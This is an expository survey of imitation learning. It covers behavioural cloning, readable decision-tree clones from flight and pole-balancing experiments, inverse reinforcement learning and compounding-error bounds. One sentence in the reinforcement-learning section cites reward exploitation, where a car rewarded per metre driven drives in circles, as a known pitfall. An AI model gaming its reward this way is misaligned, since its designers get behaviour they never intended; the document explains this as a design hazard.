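# Imitation Learning and the Decision Logic of Learned Agents

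## Policies, demonstrations and what it means to know an agent's decision logic

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which an agent learns to act from records of how an expert acted. The expert may be a human operator, a planning program or an already trained network. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines the aim as approximating the expert's policy, the rule by which the expert picks an action in each situation. It gives "learning from demonstration" and "apprenticeship learning" as other names for the field. Robotics relies on imitation learning. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) lists demonstrations among the kinds of experience from which robots now learn physical behaviour, along with simulated interaction and feedback from real execution.

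Good performance does not show how a copy makes its decisions. A network may steer a car correctly because it responds to the bend ahead, or because it responds to the marker board that stands before every bend on the training track. Nobody could tell which by watching the car on that track, but a network that relied on the boards might fail to steer correctly if they were removed.

### A car on a track

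*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) describes a learner that drove a kart around a video game track at a fixed speed, controlling only the steering. Five times a second, it turned the colours of a game image, shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels, into a steering value between −1 and 1.

The *state*, s, is the situation in which the agent has to act. In a simplified driving example, it consists of the car's distance from the centre line and its distance to the next bend. The *action*, a, is what the agent does in that state, which here is to steer left, steer right or go straight. A *policy*, π, assigns an action to every state or, if it involves chance, a probability to each action in every state. The expert's policy is π*. The learner can only choose among the policies it can represent, which form its *policy class*,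 Π. Ross and colleagues restricted theirs to weighted sums of pixel colours. *Realizability* is the assumption that Π contains the policy to be learned, here the human driver's, which is a strong assumption when Π contains only weighted sums of pixel colours.

The *horizon*, T, is the number of steps in the task. One lap of the kart track gave Ross and colleagues about 1,000 data points, so T is roughly 1,000.

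The *state distribution* is how often each state comes up when a particular policy controls the car. Ross and colleagues write d_π for its average over all T steps. It depends on both the policy and the track. A clumsy driver sees the verge more often than a careful one, who spends nearly the whole lap near the centre line. In ordinary supervised learning, where a program learns to predict labels from examples, a wrong prediction does not alter the next example, but a steering mistake changes the state the car reaches next.

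To score a policy, let C(s, a) be the *cost* of taking action a in state s, on a scale from 0 to 1. Say it is 1 if the car is off the track after the action and 0 otherwise. The *total cost* J(π) is the expected sum of these costs over the lap, which equals T times the average cost per step under d_π:

J(π) = T × E[C(s, π(s))], with s drawn from d_π.

A policy that has the car off the track in 2% of 1,000 steps has J(π) = 20. Much of the literature counts rewards instead. If each step on the track earns a reward of 1, the *return*, the total reward over the lap, is 980 for the same policy. (Many texts also shrink later rewards by a factor γ per step. With γ = 1 the return is the plain sum.)

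J(π) measures the performance of a whole policy. To evaluate a single decision, the field uses the *Q-function*, which *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (2014) defines in cost form as the expected future cost of taking action a in state s and following policy π from then on. Suppose the car is at the right-hand edge of a straight and the expert will take over after one action. Steering left has a Q-value of 0. Steering right puts the car on the grass, and if the expert needs four steps to bring it back, the Q-value is 4. If a policy with no grass in its training data takes over instead, the Q-value of steering right may be in the hundreds. The *recovery cost*, u, is the largest gap of this kind over all states and actions that can arise when the expert takes over after the action.

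Conventions vary between papers. In *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, for instance, Li (2025) writes H for the horizon and defines Q in terms of rewards, so higher values are better.

### Learning without seeing the cost

In *reinforcement learning* the agent finds its policy by trial and error. It acts, receives a reward, and shifts towards actions that led to a higher return. Someone must therefore write the reward function, which is often harder than demonstrating the task, and the agent must be free to make mistakes while it explores. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) describe problems with both requirements in the Stanford textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*. An agent can exploit a carelessly written reward in unintended ways (a car rewarded per metre driven may earn a high return by driving in circles), and exploration with a real robot can be costly or dangerous.

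Imitation learning trains an agent from demonstrations. The data typically consist of pairs of states and expert actions and, as *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) states, contain no reward. This saves the designer work, but Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis stress that such a learner is not generally meant to outperform its expert, although some methods are designed to. Gammelli and colleagues advise considering reinforcement learning where a good simulator makes practice easy, and warn that an inconsistent expert is a poor one to imitate.

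The data don't include the cost, so the learner has to minimise something else, usually a *surrogate loss*, ℓ, which measures disagreement with the expert. In its simplest form, ℓ is 1 when the learner's action differs from the expert's and 0 when they match. For a continuous steering value, ℓ can be the squared difference. The *error rate*, ε, is the average 0–1 loss over a distribution of states. Behavioural cloning, the simplest method, fits a policy to the recorded pairs and so minimises the loss under the expert's state distribution. Ross and colleagues instead want a small loss under d_π, the distribution of states the learner itself will reach. A policy could have ε = 0.01 on the expert's states and 0.3 on its own, so an error rate means little unless we know which states it was measured on.

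Disagreement with the expert is also a crude measure of cost. Starting a gentle correction on a wide straight one step before the expert would is harmless, but it counts as one error, the same as driving off the road at a hairpin. Ross and colleagues avoid having to specify the true cost function by seeking bounds that hold for every cost function between 0 and 1, which makes the bounds cautious.

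### What a reduction proves

Such bounds come from *reductions*. *On Reductions and Representations of Learning Problems in Euclidean Spaces* (2024) describes a reduction as solving a problem by translating it into one already solved. In machine learning, a bound on the error in the simpler problem then implies a larger bound on the error in the harder one.

*Learning Reductions that Really Work* (Beygelzimer, Daumé and colleagues, 2015) gives a standard example that applies to the car. Choosing among three actions is a three-way classification, which one can replace with three yes-or-no questions (left or not? straight or not? right or not?). One trains a predictor for each question and takes whichever action gets a yes, settling ties at random. For k actions, an average error of ε on the yes-or-no questions implies an error of at most (k − 1)ε on the choice of action. With three actions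 and 1% average error, the car picks the wrong action in at most 2% of states.

The proof assumes the 1% without showing that any predictor can reach it. Beygelzimer and colleagues show how this can fail with a single feature and three classes in a row. For the car, suppose the predictors see only the lateral position, and each must split the track into left and right at a single line and answer yes on only one side. The driver steers right in the left third, goes straight in the middle and steers left in the right third. One line settles "steer right or not?" and another settles "steer left or not?", but no single line separates the middle third from both of the others. If the car spends equal time in each third, the best predictor for "straight or not?" is wrong a third of the time, for instance by always answering no. The average error over the three questions is then 1/9, and the theorem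 allows a wrong action in up to 2/9 of states. The error rate reaches that limit, because in the middle third all three predictors answer no and the random tie-break picks the wrong action two times in three.

Noise in the demonstrations can have the same effect. If the driver passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, and nothing in the state distinguishes the two cases, no predictor can achieve a low ε. Beygelzimer and colleagues concede that guarantees of this type become vacuous when the simpler problems are inherently noisy. Su, Wang and Chang (2026) are similarly careful about their more general framework in *Structuring Relations Among Learning Paradigms via Protocol–Objective–Resource Reductions*. They present its reductions as worst-case statements under stated assumptions, and do not claim that typical performance, benchmark results or training difficulty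 carry over.

The usual assumption in imitation learning is that supervised learning produces a policy with error rate ε on the expert's states. This assumption implies an upper bound on J(π) − J(π*), which is how much worse the learned policy drives than the expert. For behavioural cloning, the bound grows with the square of the horizon T. Whether ε is small for a given track, camera and policy class has to be measured.

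### A decision tree for the same car

A *decision tree* is a policy that one can read as a series of questions. Suppose the lap runs anticlockwise, so that every bend goes left. Three tests are enough for a passable driver:

```
More than 1 m right of centre?
├─ yes: steer left
└─ no: More than 1 m left of centre?
       ├─ yes: steer right
       └─ no: Bend within 20 m?
              ├─ yes: steer left
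              └─ no: go straight
```

For a car 0.4 m right of centre with a bend 15 m ahead, the answers to the tests are no, no and yes, so the car steers left. Every state follows exactly one path from the top test to an action at the bottom (a *leaf*), and that path also serves as a reason for the action. Two tests on the same feature also separate the middle of the track from both sides, which a single line could not do.

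A program can grow such a tree from demonstrations. Say a short recording holds 100 states. In 35 of them the car was more than a metre right of centre and the driver steered left. In 20 it was more than a metre left and the driver steered right. In 10 it was near the centre with a bend close ahead and the driver steered left. In the remaining 35 the driver went straight. The program tries many features and thresholds and scores each split by how unmixed the actions are in the two resulting groups. "More than 1 m right?" scores well because it puts 35 states with a single action on one side. The program then repeats the search on the other 65, and stops dividing a group when it contains only one action or is too small to divide.

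Each test in this kind of tree compares one feature with one threshold, so the tree divides the space of states into rectangles. If a driver steers earlier the more the car's nose points outwards, the boundary between steering and not steering depends on both position and heading, and it is slanted. The tree can only approximate a slanted boundary in steps. A close approximation takes many tests, so an accurate tree can be far too big to read.

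### What "knowing the decision logic" can mean

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* (Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz, 2021) describes the 37th move that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played in its second game against Lee Sedol. The move surprised Lee and the commentators, and David Silver, one of the program's developers, reportedly could not explain it until he had examined the program's calculations. It is not obvious what would have counted as an explanation. People who ask for an agent's decision logic may want any of at least three different things, and having one does not provide the others.

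Some people want *a rule that reproduces the agent's actions*. If the tree above picks the same action as a neural network in 97% of the states the network visits, it has a *fidelity* of 97% under that distribution, and it predicts what the network will do in similar states. A tree trained for this purpose is an *extracted policy*. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) calls it a surrogate model and separates it from policies that are readable by design, which have no second, opaque policy to misdescribe. Trees are the most common surrogates, accounting for 17 of the 34 works that Saulières lists. But agreement on actions does not show that the network works the way the tree does. The tree tests the distance to the bend, while the network may be responding to the marker board, and their actions match as long as a board stands before every bend.

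To find that out, one needs to know *the features that cause the actions*. One can test for these by removing the board and leaving the bend, or by putting a board on a straight, and seeing whether the wheel turns. More laps of the ordinary track will not help, because board and bend always occur together there. Gammelli and colleagues observe that demonstrations contain plenty of information irrelevant to the task, so a learner has many chances to pick up the wrong cue. Knowing the causes, one can predict how the agent will respond when a particular part of the scene changes, including in combinations that no demonstration contained. Dazeley and colleagues call an account of how an input led to an output a "reaction" explanation, and count it as the lowest level because it leaves out what the agent is trying to achieve.

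A person can have an agent's complete decision rule and still not know which parts of the input cause its actions. The kart's controller has 1,425 weights, one for each of the three colour values of every pixel in a 25 × 19 image. Someone who printed them all would still have to work out whether the controller steers in response to the edge of the track or the background beyond it.

The most ambitious request is to know *the goal or plan behind the actions*. Dazeley and colleagues call the agent's current objective its "disposition". Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis distinguish learning "why" an expert acts as it does from learning only "how", as in ordinary imitation. They assign the "why" to *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from the expert's behaviour and then derives a policy from it. Knowing the correct goal is the most useful for prediction, because the goal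 still applies when the usual way of reaching it fails. If a fallen tree blocks a driver's usual line, a list of past steering actions offers little guidance, but someone who knows that the driver wants to finish the lap quickly can guess at a detour.

The agent's goal is also the easiest of the three to get wrong. Different goals can produce the same laps. On a narrow track, "stay near the centre" and "finish as fast as possible" may call for nearly identical steering, and only a track with a short cut would reveal the difference. Some agents also have no goal in any useful sense. The kart's controller multiplies pixel colours by fixed weights and adds up the results, without comparing possible futures, so "it wants to finish the lap" describes what the human driver wanted. A system that searches ahead or switches between sub-goals does have a goal worth looking for.

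Someone who has to train or vouch for such an agent can therefore sensibly start by fitting a policy to the demonstrations, then correct it on the states it reaches when it drives, since those states determine J(π). The next step is to change the scene to find which features affect the policy's actions. They can then extract a tree or another readable rule from the policy and test whether that rule explains the policy on states and scene changes not used in the extraction.

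## Turning an operator's recorded actions into readable rules

Behavioural cloning began partly as a way to write down skills that people have but cannot describe. Donald Michie, a British artificial-intelligence researcher, coined the phrase in 1993. Sammut (1996) recounts in *Automatic construction of reactive control systems using symbolic machine learning* that Michie, Bain and Hayes-Michie had already demonstrated the method in 1990 on the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. Sammut calls such skills *subcognitive* because people perform them without thinking or consciously knowing how. A fighter pilot, for example, often has to act faster than conscious thought allows, whereas the pilot of a 747 has time to plan because the flaps take several seconds to move and the heavy aircraft responds slowly.

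Asking operators to explain their skill doesn't work well. Urbančič and Bratko asked people who had learned to control a simulated container crane to describe how they did it, either to a novice or for use in a control program, and no program based on their explanations succeeded. Six of the twelve volunteers had learned from a moving picture of the crane. The other six saw only instrument readings and didn't know they were controlling a crane, yet they did just as well. Sammut takes this as a sign that the skill involves no conscious reasoning about the physics, though twelve people are a small sample.

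People can put some of their skill into words, however. *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes a system called Parvaz, whose users corrected a faulty autopilot either by editing its rules or by taking over the controls. They wrote rules for most of the flight, but some found it easier to demonstrate the difficult parts, especially the landing.

The programme rested on the claim that recordings of experts could supply rules that introspection could not. *Building symbolic representations of intuitive real-time skills from performance data* (Michie and Camacho, 1994) states that learning programs, given enough of a trained expert's recorded behaviour, can construct rules that behave much like the expert when run. It calls the resulting policies *clones* and describes them as symbolic representations of subcognitive behaviour. The second description is a stronger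 claim, because a set of rules may reproduce what an expert does without representing how the expert does it.

In *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill*, Bratko set two separate goals for behavioural cloning: to produce clones that carry out the task reliably, and to produce *transparent* clones, which make the operator's skill explicit. He wanted transparency partly because operators' own instructions, though useful, are too vague to program from, and a readable clone could fill in what they leave out. An engineer can also modify a readable clone to remove an unwanted habit. Above all, Bratko wanted to understand what exceptional operators do, and why, so that less gifted ones could learn it. Ideally, the account of their skill would include goals, plans and causes, in terms of things the operator can see.

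These aims determined the choice of learning method. Sammut left neural networks out of his review because their output is hard to interpret. This excluded systems such as ALVINN, which learned to steer a road vehicle from a human driver. Michie and his colleagues mostly used decision trees.

### Learning to fly

The best-known experiment, reported in *Learning to Fly* (Sammut, Hurst and colleagues, 1992), used a flight simulator. Bain and Sammut later described the procedure in detail. Three people each flew the same flight plan 30 times. They took off and climbed to 2,000 feet, levelled out, turned right, turned left to head back, lined up with the runway, descended and landed. Whenever a pilot moved the stick or changed the thrust or flaps, the simulator recorded the action together with the aircraft's position, speed, orientation and other readings. Each flight produced up to 1,000 events,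 and the full set contained about 90,000.

The researchers built a separate autopilot for each pilot because people fly the same plan in different ways. One pilot may hold a steady altitude with the throttle, another with repeated small movements of the elevators, the surfaces that tip the nose up or down. Mixing their recordings would have paired similar states with conflicting actions. The researchers divided each flight into its seven stages and used C4.5, a standard decision-tree program, to grow four trees per stage, one each for the elevators, the "rollers" that bank the aircraft, the thrust and the flaps. Each pilot's autopilot consisted of 28 trees, and a hand-written program decided when to move from one stage to the next.

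Reaction time complicated the data. Pilots respond to what the aircraft was doing a moment earlier, and people take at least a second to respond to a sudden event. The simulator therefore kept a short history and paired each action with an earlier state. When the finished trees flew the aircraft, the autopilot delayed their output by the same amount and averaged successive settings to move the controls smoothly. A fixed delay is only approximate, because nobody knows exactly which event a pilot was responding to, and good pilots often act on what they expect to happen next.

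The recordings were also noisy, and a tree that fits every recorded action will contain branches that only reproduce the operator's mistakes. *Pruning* removes branches that are based on little data or add little accuracy. The researchers pruned each tree lightly at first, then more heavily, testing it in the simulator each time until it could no longer control the aircraft. They kept the smallest version that still worked.

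For one pilot, the elevator tree for take-off came down to two tests:

```
Nose more than 4° above the horizon?
├─ yes: hold the pitch level
└─ no: Airspeed above zero?
       ├─ yes: pull back strongly
       └─ no: hold the pitch level
```

While the aircraft stands still, the rule leaves the stick alone. Once the aircraft is rolling, the rule pulls the stick well back until the nose has risen 4°. Because of the built-in delay, the nose keeps rising past that threshold and usually reaches about 11°, close to the angle the pilot usually reached. A reader who doesn't know about the delay would wrongly conclude that the pilot aimed for a climb angle of 4°.

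The rules for the long left turn show how separate trees can work together. The roller tree banks the aircraft to the left until its wings tilt by more than 8°, as long as the compass heading has not passed 114°. The elevator tree leaves the stick level while the wings are within 2° of horizontal, pulls back gently for a moderate tilt and pulls harder beyond 10°. Neither tree refers to the other's output, but banking tilts the wings, which triggers the elevator rule and produces a coordinated turn. Bain and Sammut mention that the actual turning rules were quite complex and that they pruned them far more than usual to make them understandable in print, so these short rules illustrate how the controller works but are not the rules used to fly the turn.

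The procedure served Bratko's first goal much more directly than his second. It selected the smallest tree that could fly the plan, but never checked whether the tree reached its decisions the way the pilot did.

### Clones that outperform their teachers

The autopilots flew very smoothly, in some respects more smoothly than the people they copied. Michie and his colleagues had seen this *clean-up effect* in their pole-balancing study. Bratko reports that it occurred occasionally in every domain where researchers had tried cloning, including crane control.

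Pruning gives a simple explanation of how a clone can perform more consistently than the pilot it copies. Suppose a pilot meets similar situations 100 times, responds well in 90 and makes mistakes in the other ten through inattention. A pruned leaf covering all 100 cases outputs the most common action, so the clone responds well every time. This works only if the mistakes are scattered. If the pilot regularly reacts too late in a certain kind of turn, most of the recorded reactions for that turn are late, and the clone will copy them.

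Camacho and Brazdil (2001), in *Improving the Robustness and Encoding Complexity of Behavioural Clones*, measured the effect on a simulated F-16 fighter. Camacho himself flew 90 level left turns, with randomly chosen target values for altitude, bank angle and final heading, and the researchers used half the flights to train the clones. They then compared how far pilot and clone strayed from the targets on average:

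| | Altitude (ft) | Climb rate (ft/min) | Bank angle (°) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human pilot | 21–22 | 194 | 0.7 |
| Clone grown with C4.5 | 34–36 | 94–95 | 0.5 |
| Clone grown with CART | 14–15 | 104–105 | 0.4 |

CART, another tree-growing program, can combine several features in a single test and output numbers, whereas C4.5 outputs categories. The CART clone beat the pilot on all three measures, while the C4.5 clone held altitude less well than he did. The clean-up effect therefore depends on the learning method as well as on the pilot's slips.

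A clone that flies better than its pilot is useful to anyone who needs an autopilot, and it qualifies Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis's view that imitators are not generally meant to outperform their experts. It is a problem for someone studying the pilot, because the clone must differ from the pilot somewhere, and one cannot tell from the tree alone whether it leaves out only the pilot's mistakes or also something the pilot does for a reason.

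### Balancing a pole

Bratko's own case study gives the clearest evidence that people who can perform a task cannot always describe how they do it. Eight students learned to control a simulated cart with a pole hinged on top. They had to bring the cart from two metres left of centre to the middle of the track and keep it there for two seconds without letting the pole fall. They could only choose whether a constant 10-newton force pushed the cart left or right. The students did not know what they were controlling. They saw only four bars labelled A, B, C and D, which represented the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The simulation ran at an eighth of normal speed, and each student had 150 attempts.

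Two students who had succeeded at least once then tried to turn their skill into a program. Over about a week, they wrote many versions, typically around 30 lines long, but none completed the task. The best version brought the cart to the centre, but the pole then fell immediately.

Yet a controller for this task fits on one line. With x for the cart's position, θ for the pole's angle and a dot for rate of change, classical control theory gives

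F = k₁x + k₂ẋ + k₃θ + k₄θ̇

with four fixed weights. It is enough to work out F about 50 times a second and push right when it is positive and left when it is negative. The students had all four quantities in front of them and still did not find such a rule. In their report they wrote that some of their decisions were reflexes of which they were probably unaware. They also complained that a program limited to the current readings could not take account of how long a reading had been moving in one direction, which had mattered a good deal when they controlled the system by hand.

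One of them, Andrej Zalar, later tried machine learning. He recorded two careful demonstrations, starting from opposite ends of the track, and gave them to RETIS, a program that grows *regression trees*, whose leaves contain formulas instead of fixed actions. One heavily pruned tree had three leaves. The cart's position determined which leaf applied, and each leaf contained a weighted sum of the four readings. This tree balanced the pole well. The comparison with the handwritten programs is somewhat unfair, because by then Zalar knew what the system was and could watch an animated picture of it.

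Bratko then compared the clone's behaviour with Zalar's. The tree was short, readable and successful, but it described Zalar's behaviour poorly. Zalar typically pushed in the same direction for five to eight time steps before switching. The clone switched about five times as often as Zalar, which was almost as often as it could. Its motion looked more like that of the textbook rule than like Zalar's.

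Bratko blamed the numerical variables. People balancing a pole can see that it leans left, is swinging back, or has just passed upright. They can hardly read its exact angular velocity off a screen, and they don't evaluate a formula several times a second. The crane operators' instructions had also been full of features people can see, with phrases about acting a little before a maximum or waiting until the motion was steady.

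He therefore translated Zalar's recordings into these coarser terms, recording each reading only as positive, zero or negative. He added the direction of the previous push to give the learner some history, then dropped every time point at which none of these values had changed, leaving 400 of the original 999. From these, a decision-tree program produced a short strategy. A controller that is pushing left continues as long as the pole is rotating left. Once the pole is swinging back from a leftward lean, the controller keeps pushing left until the pole is about upright, then switches to pushing right. The same rules apply with left and right exchanged.

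The data support one part of this rule more strongly than the other. When Zalar was pushing left and the pole was rotating left or not rotating, he kept pushing left in all 85 recorded cases. In the mirror-image situation, he kept pushing right in 105 of 106 cases. He was much less consistent about when to switch. With the pole leaning left or upright and rotating right, he kept pushing left in 62 cases and switched to pushing right in 35.

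The cart does not appear in the tree, even though the task was to move it to the centre. According to Bratko, the operator steers the cart indirectly, by switching at unequal angles on the left and right, which makes the pole swing unevenly and so accelerates the cart. To get a working controller, Bratko had to add the details. He found that switching when the pole had fallen back to 40% of its last maximum angle matched Zalar's traces well, and he worked out by experiment simple rules for when to accelerate left or right. The resulting clone was far from optimal, but it worked with changed starting positions and a changed cart, and its traces looked very similar to Zalar's.

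This is better evidence about Zalar's skill than the numerical tree provides, because it fits how often he switched as well as whether he succeeded. It is still limited, since the study reconstructs one person's skill from two recordings. Bratko also selected the tree from several produced by different pruning levels, because it seemed to capture the strategy most neatly. He set the switching angle by comparing traces, so their similarity is partly built in. He calls the result only "a likely correct reconstruction". A stricter test would measure the clone's fidelity on demonstrations not used to build it.

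### Brittle clones and long rules

The early clones often failed outside the conditions of the recordings. Sammut reports that neither the flight rules nor the crane rules could deal with disturbances or much variation in the starting conditions. He traces the weakness to the demonstrations. In calm air, a pilot who has reached the right altitude and heading doesn't need to do anything more, so the recordings contain few examples of getting back on course. If a gust then pushes the clone off course, it has learned little about how to recover. Arentz found in 1994 that pilots who trained in a simulator with random disturbances produced much more robust clones, because they had to keep correcting and the data included those corrections.

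The rules were also often too long to read. Bain and Sammut give the size of the original rules in lines of program code, which overstates the size of the underlying trees by a factor of less than two. The take-off stage needed 221 lines and the landing needed 8,542, too many to use for teaching a student to land. Even short rules did not always match a pilot's understanding. A pilot who is too low knows that the aircraft must climb and then chooses between more throttle and a higher nose. The clone's rules connected instrument readings directly to stick movements, without representing the goal of climbing.

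Michie and Camacho's 1994 chapter describes an F-16 autopilot made of 72 learned behaviours that controlled the aircraft more tightly than the human pilot did. In 1995, the same two researchers published a notice in *AI Magazine* (Vol. 16, No. 2) titled "Behavioral Cloning: A Correction". Camacho and Brazdil later wrote that the 1992 and 1994 experiments had shown the controllers to be highly complex and not robust. Camacho's 2001 measurements are therefore a safer basis than the 1994 chapter for judging the clean-up effect on the F-16.

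### Learning goals apart from actions

Several groups responded by separating the operator's goals from the control actions that achieve them. A policy with an explicit target, such as a nose angle of 10°, can work towards that target from states absent from the demonstrations.

An early version, Stirling's CHURPS, obtained much of this knowledge directly from the expert. The expert rated from 0 to 1 how strongly each control affects each quantity of interest, and a program worked out which control to use for each deviation, including when some controls had failed. The target for the left turn became a roll within two degrees of 25°, along with ranges for pitch, airspeed and climb speed. Bain and Sammut judged the resulting controllers smoother and more robust than clones, but they required much more help from the expert.

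Their own method, GRAIL, learns both parts from recordings. One set of rules, the *effects*, predicts what a control does to the aircraft. For example, pulling the stick back to −0.28 raises the nose at a rate of 3 units. Another set, the *goals*, specifies what the aircraft should be doing at each point. The learned goals for take-off are easy to follow if the angles are read in tenths of a degree, as in the flight logs. The nose should stay level during the run along the runway, rise to 2° and then 4°, and go to 10° once the aircraft is about 68 feet up. It should drop back to 4° at roughly 1,919 feet and to 2° just below 2,000 feet.

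The controller compares the target with the current state and looks for a control setting that will close the gap between them. Suppose the aircraft is at 500 feet with its nose at 7°. The goal rule gives 10°, so the nose must rise. The controller picks the effect rule whose predicted rate is closest to the required rate and applies that rule's stick position. The same few rules work if a gust has pushed the nose down to 1°, whereas a rule that maps readings directly to stick movements would need examples of that situation.

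GRAIL needed 65 lines for take-off, compared with the older clone's 221, and one recorded flight instead of 30. For the landing stage it needed 680 lines instead of 8,542. The landing figures overstate GRAIL's advantage, because its controller made a reasonable approach to the runway but could not yet land, whereas the older clone could. Bain and Sammut also had no firm evidence at that point that the method was more robust.

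Camacho and Brazdil's F-16 clones also used explicit targets, but their output was a change to the controls. Earlier clones had to store a stick position for every range of situations. Camacho and Brazdil thought it implausible that people do this, and modelled the pilot as someone who makes a correction, waits for its effect and corrects again. One tree determines whether a change is necessary, and another determines how large it should be. In the recordings, moments without a change outnumbered moments with one by 36 to 1, so a tree that always predicted no change would have been right about 97% of the time. They therefore trained the first tree on equal numbers of both. The C4.5 version completed all 90 turns, although a turn counted as completed as long as the aircraft didn't crash.

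Isaac and Sammut (2003) gave stronger evidence of robustness in *Goal-Directed Learning to Fly*. Their system also learned goal settings separately from the skill of reaching them, and it flew a realistic aircraft simulation in turbulence. They then reused the learned manoeuvres on a flight path that included new manoeuvres. They wrote the policy as *model trees*, which have formulas in their leaves, like Zalar's regression trees. They report that the trees were compact and readable. Performance improved when they allowed for the pilots' reaction times and habit of anticipating the next goal.

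A year later, in *Learning to Fly Simple and Robust*, Šuc, Bratko and Sammut combined explicit goals with Bratko's qualitative descriptions. Their pilots flew a circuit through eight square "windows" in the sky and landed. From some of the recordings, the learning program extracted a steering strategy with two parts: the further left the next window is, the more the aircraft should bank left, and the higher the window is, the more the nose should point up. The strategy does not specify how much more. A separately learned linear model of the aircraft translates the desired bank and pitch into stick movements.

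The researchers tested whether those two relations were enough to produce the skill or whether success depended on well-chosen numbers. They took a slightly fuller strategy from a more experienced pilot, in which the flap setting also affects pitch. They then generated 50 random numerical controllers consistent with it and with a few common-sense conditions, such as no banking when the window is straight ahead. Of the 50, 27 completed or nearly completed the circuit. Ten of the fully successful controllers then flew in turbulence, which the demonstrations had not contained, and all ten completed or nearly completed the circuit. Eight of the ten also flew a changed route that included a climbing right turn no pilot had demonstrated.

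Many different controllers succeed by following the rule, which supports it as an explanation of how the task can be done. This is weaker evidence that the pilots followed the rule, since they might have been doing something else that works equally well. The researchers also supplied part of the structure by choosing bank, pitch, airspeed and flaps as the quantities to set targets for, and the learned rule for airspeed depended on the layout of this particular circuit.

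### Inferring a reward

In all these systems, a goal is a target value for something the researchers chose to measure. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a more general kind of goal, a reward function, from the expert's behaviour. It assumes the expert acts optimally or at least tries to. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) set out the problem and three algorithms for it.

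Rewards are attractive because they can remain valid where policies do not. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto describe policies as typically very complex and rewards as often fairly succinct. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes rewards as easier than policies to transfer to other agents and to slightly different environments.

The difficulty is that behaviour does not determine the reward. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of university lecture slides, derives the condition that a reward has to meet. Let R(s) be the reward for being in state s, and V(s) the expected sum of rewards from s onwards if the expert is in charge, with later rewards shrunk by γ per step. The expert's action is optimal if no other action has a higher Q-value. Since R(s) is the same whichever action the expert takes, it drops out of the comparison. What remains is

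E[V(next state) | expert's action] ≥ E[V(next state) | a], for every state and every action a.

If the reward is zero everywhere, then V is too, so both sides of the condition are zero and it holds. It also holds for any other policy, including one that drives into a wall. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* concludes that the zero reward is always a possible solution, whatever the expert did.

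Excluding the reward that is zero in every state does not help much. Suppose a car can be in two states, on the road or on the grass. Staying on course always leads to the road, swerving always leads to the grass, and the driver always stays on course. The condition is then V(road) ≥ V(grass). Because the driver returns to the road after either state, later rewards are the same and the condition reduces to R(road) ≥ R(grass). Rewards of 1 and 0 satisfy it, as do 100 and −5, or 7 and 7. Even with a perfect record of this driver, we can learn only that grass is no better than road.

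An algorithm therefore needs an extra criterion for choosing a reward. Ng and Russell favoured rewards under which the expert's action beats the next-best one by a wide margin. If rewards may range from −1 to 1, that gives the road 1 and the grass −1. The convention is sensible, but the large penalty for grass comes from it and not from anything the driver did.

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that someone who only wants good performance doesn't need to resolve the ambiguity. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights, and looked for a policy that accumulates about as much of each feature as the expert does. If a driver spends 980 of 1,000 steps on the road and 700 near the centre line, the driver's return is 980w₁ + 700w₂, where w₁ and w₂ are the weights. A learner with the same two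 totals earns the same return whatever the weights are. Abbeel and Ng proved that their algorithm comes close to the expert's performance in a few rounds, even though it may never recover the expert's reward. As with Zalar's numerical tree, the learner's success doesn't show what the expert was doing, including, in this example, whether the driver cares about the centre line.

Watching the same driver for longer on the same road would not settle that. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch confirm that even perfect information about optimal behaviour leaves the reward undetermined, and identify observations that determine it up to an added constant, which does not affect which policy is best. For experts who choose better actions more often but keep some randomness in their choices, it is enough to see behaviour under the same reward in sufficiently different environments, or with two different values of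 γ. A track with a short cut could serve as the second environment if the driver wants the same thing on both tracks.

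## How small errors in a copied policy grow over a task

The early flight clones could not recover from a gust because their pilots had rarely needed to get back on course. A clone can also leave the course in still air through its own mistake. It then has to act in states that the demonstrations barely cover, where it is more likely to make another mistake, which may take it further off course. This is usually called *drift* or *compounding error*. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that it leads to a bound on how much worse a behavioural clone can do than its demonstrator, which grows with the square of the task's length.

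### The bound and its proof

Suppose a cloned policy π has error rate ε on the expert's states, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

In the proof, the clone and the expert drive identical cars from the same starting point and with the same luck, so a bump that hits one car also hits the other. For simplicity, we assume that the expert always does the same thing in the same state.

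1. Until the clone makes a mistake, both cars are in the same state. The clone's first mistake therefore happens in a state that the expert is visiting too.
2. Over the T steps of the expert's drive, the clone's error rates average ε, so they add up to Tε. The chance that the clone makes any mistake at all is at most Tε.
3. Without a mistake, the clone's cost equals the expert's. With one, it is at most T higher, because no step costs more than 1.
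4. The expected extra cost is therefore at most Tε × T = T²ε.

On a kart lap of 1,000 steps, an error rate of 0.01% gives at most a 10% chance of any mistake and at most 100 extra steps off the track on average. At 0.1%, the bound is 1,000 extra steps, which is the whole lap, so it is no longer informative. An error rate of 1% would be excellent in many classification problems, but here the bound is 10,000 steps, ten times the length of the lap. The theorem is only informative when the error rate ε is below 1/T, where T is the number of steps.

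Duisterhof, Truong and Agrawal (2025), in *DAgger & Covariate Shift in IL*, lecture notes from a course taught by Bagnell, assume the same error rate ε at every step. A mistake at step h can affect only the T − h steps after it, so multiplying by ε and summing over all steps gives εT(T − 1)/2, about half of T²ε. The full T²ε covers policies whose errors come early, when more steps remain.

### Mistakes that feed the next prediction

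Kääriäinen published an example in 2006 in which mistakes accumulate in this way, and Ross and colleagues give its formula. A program predicts a sequence one item at a time, using the previous item as its input. In training, that input is always correct, and the program errs with probability ε. When the program runs on its own, the input is its own previous prediction.

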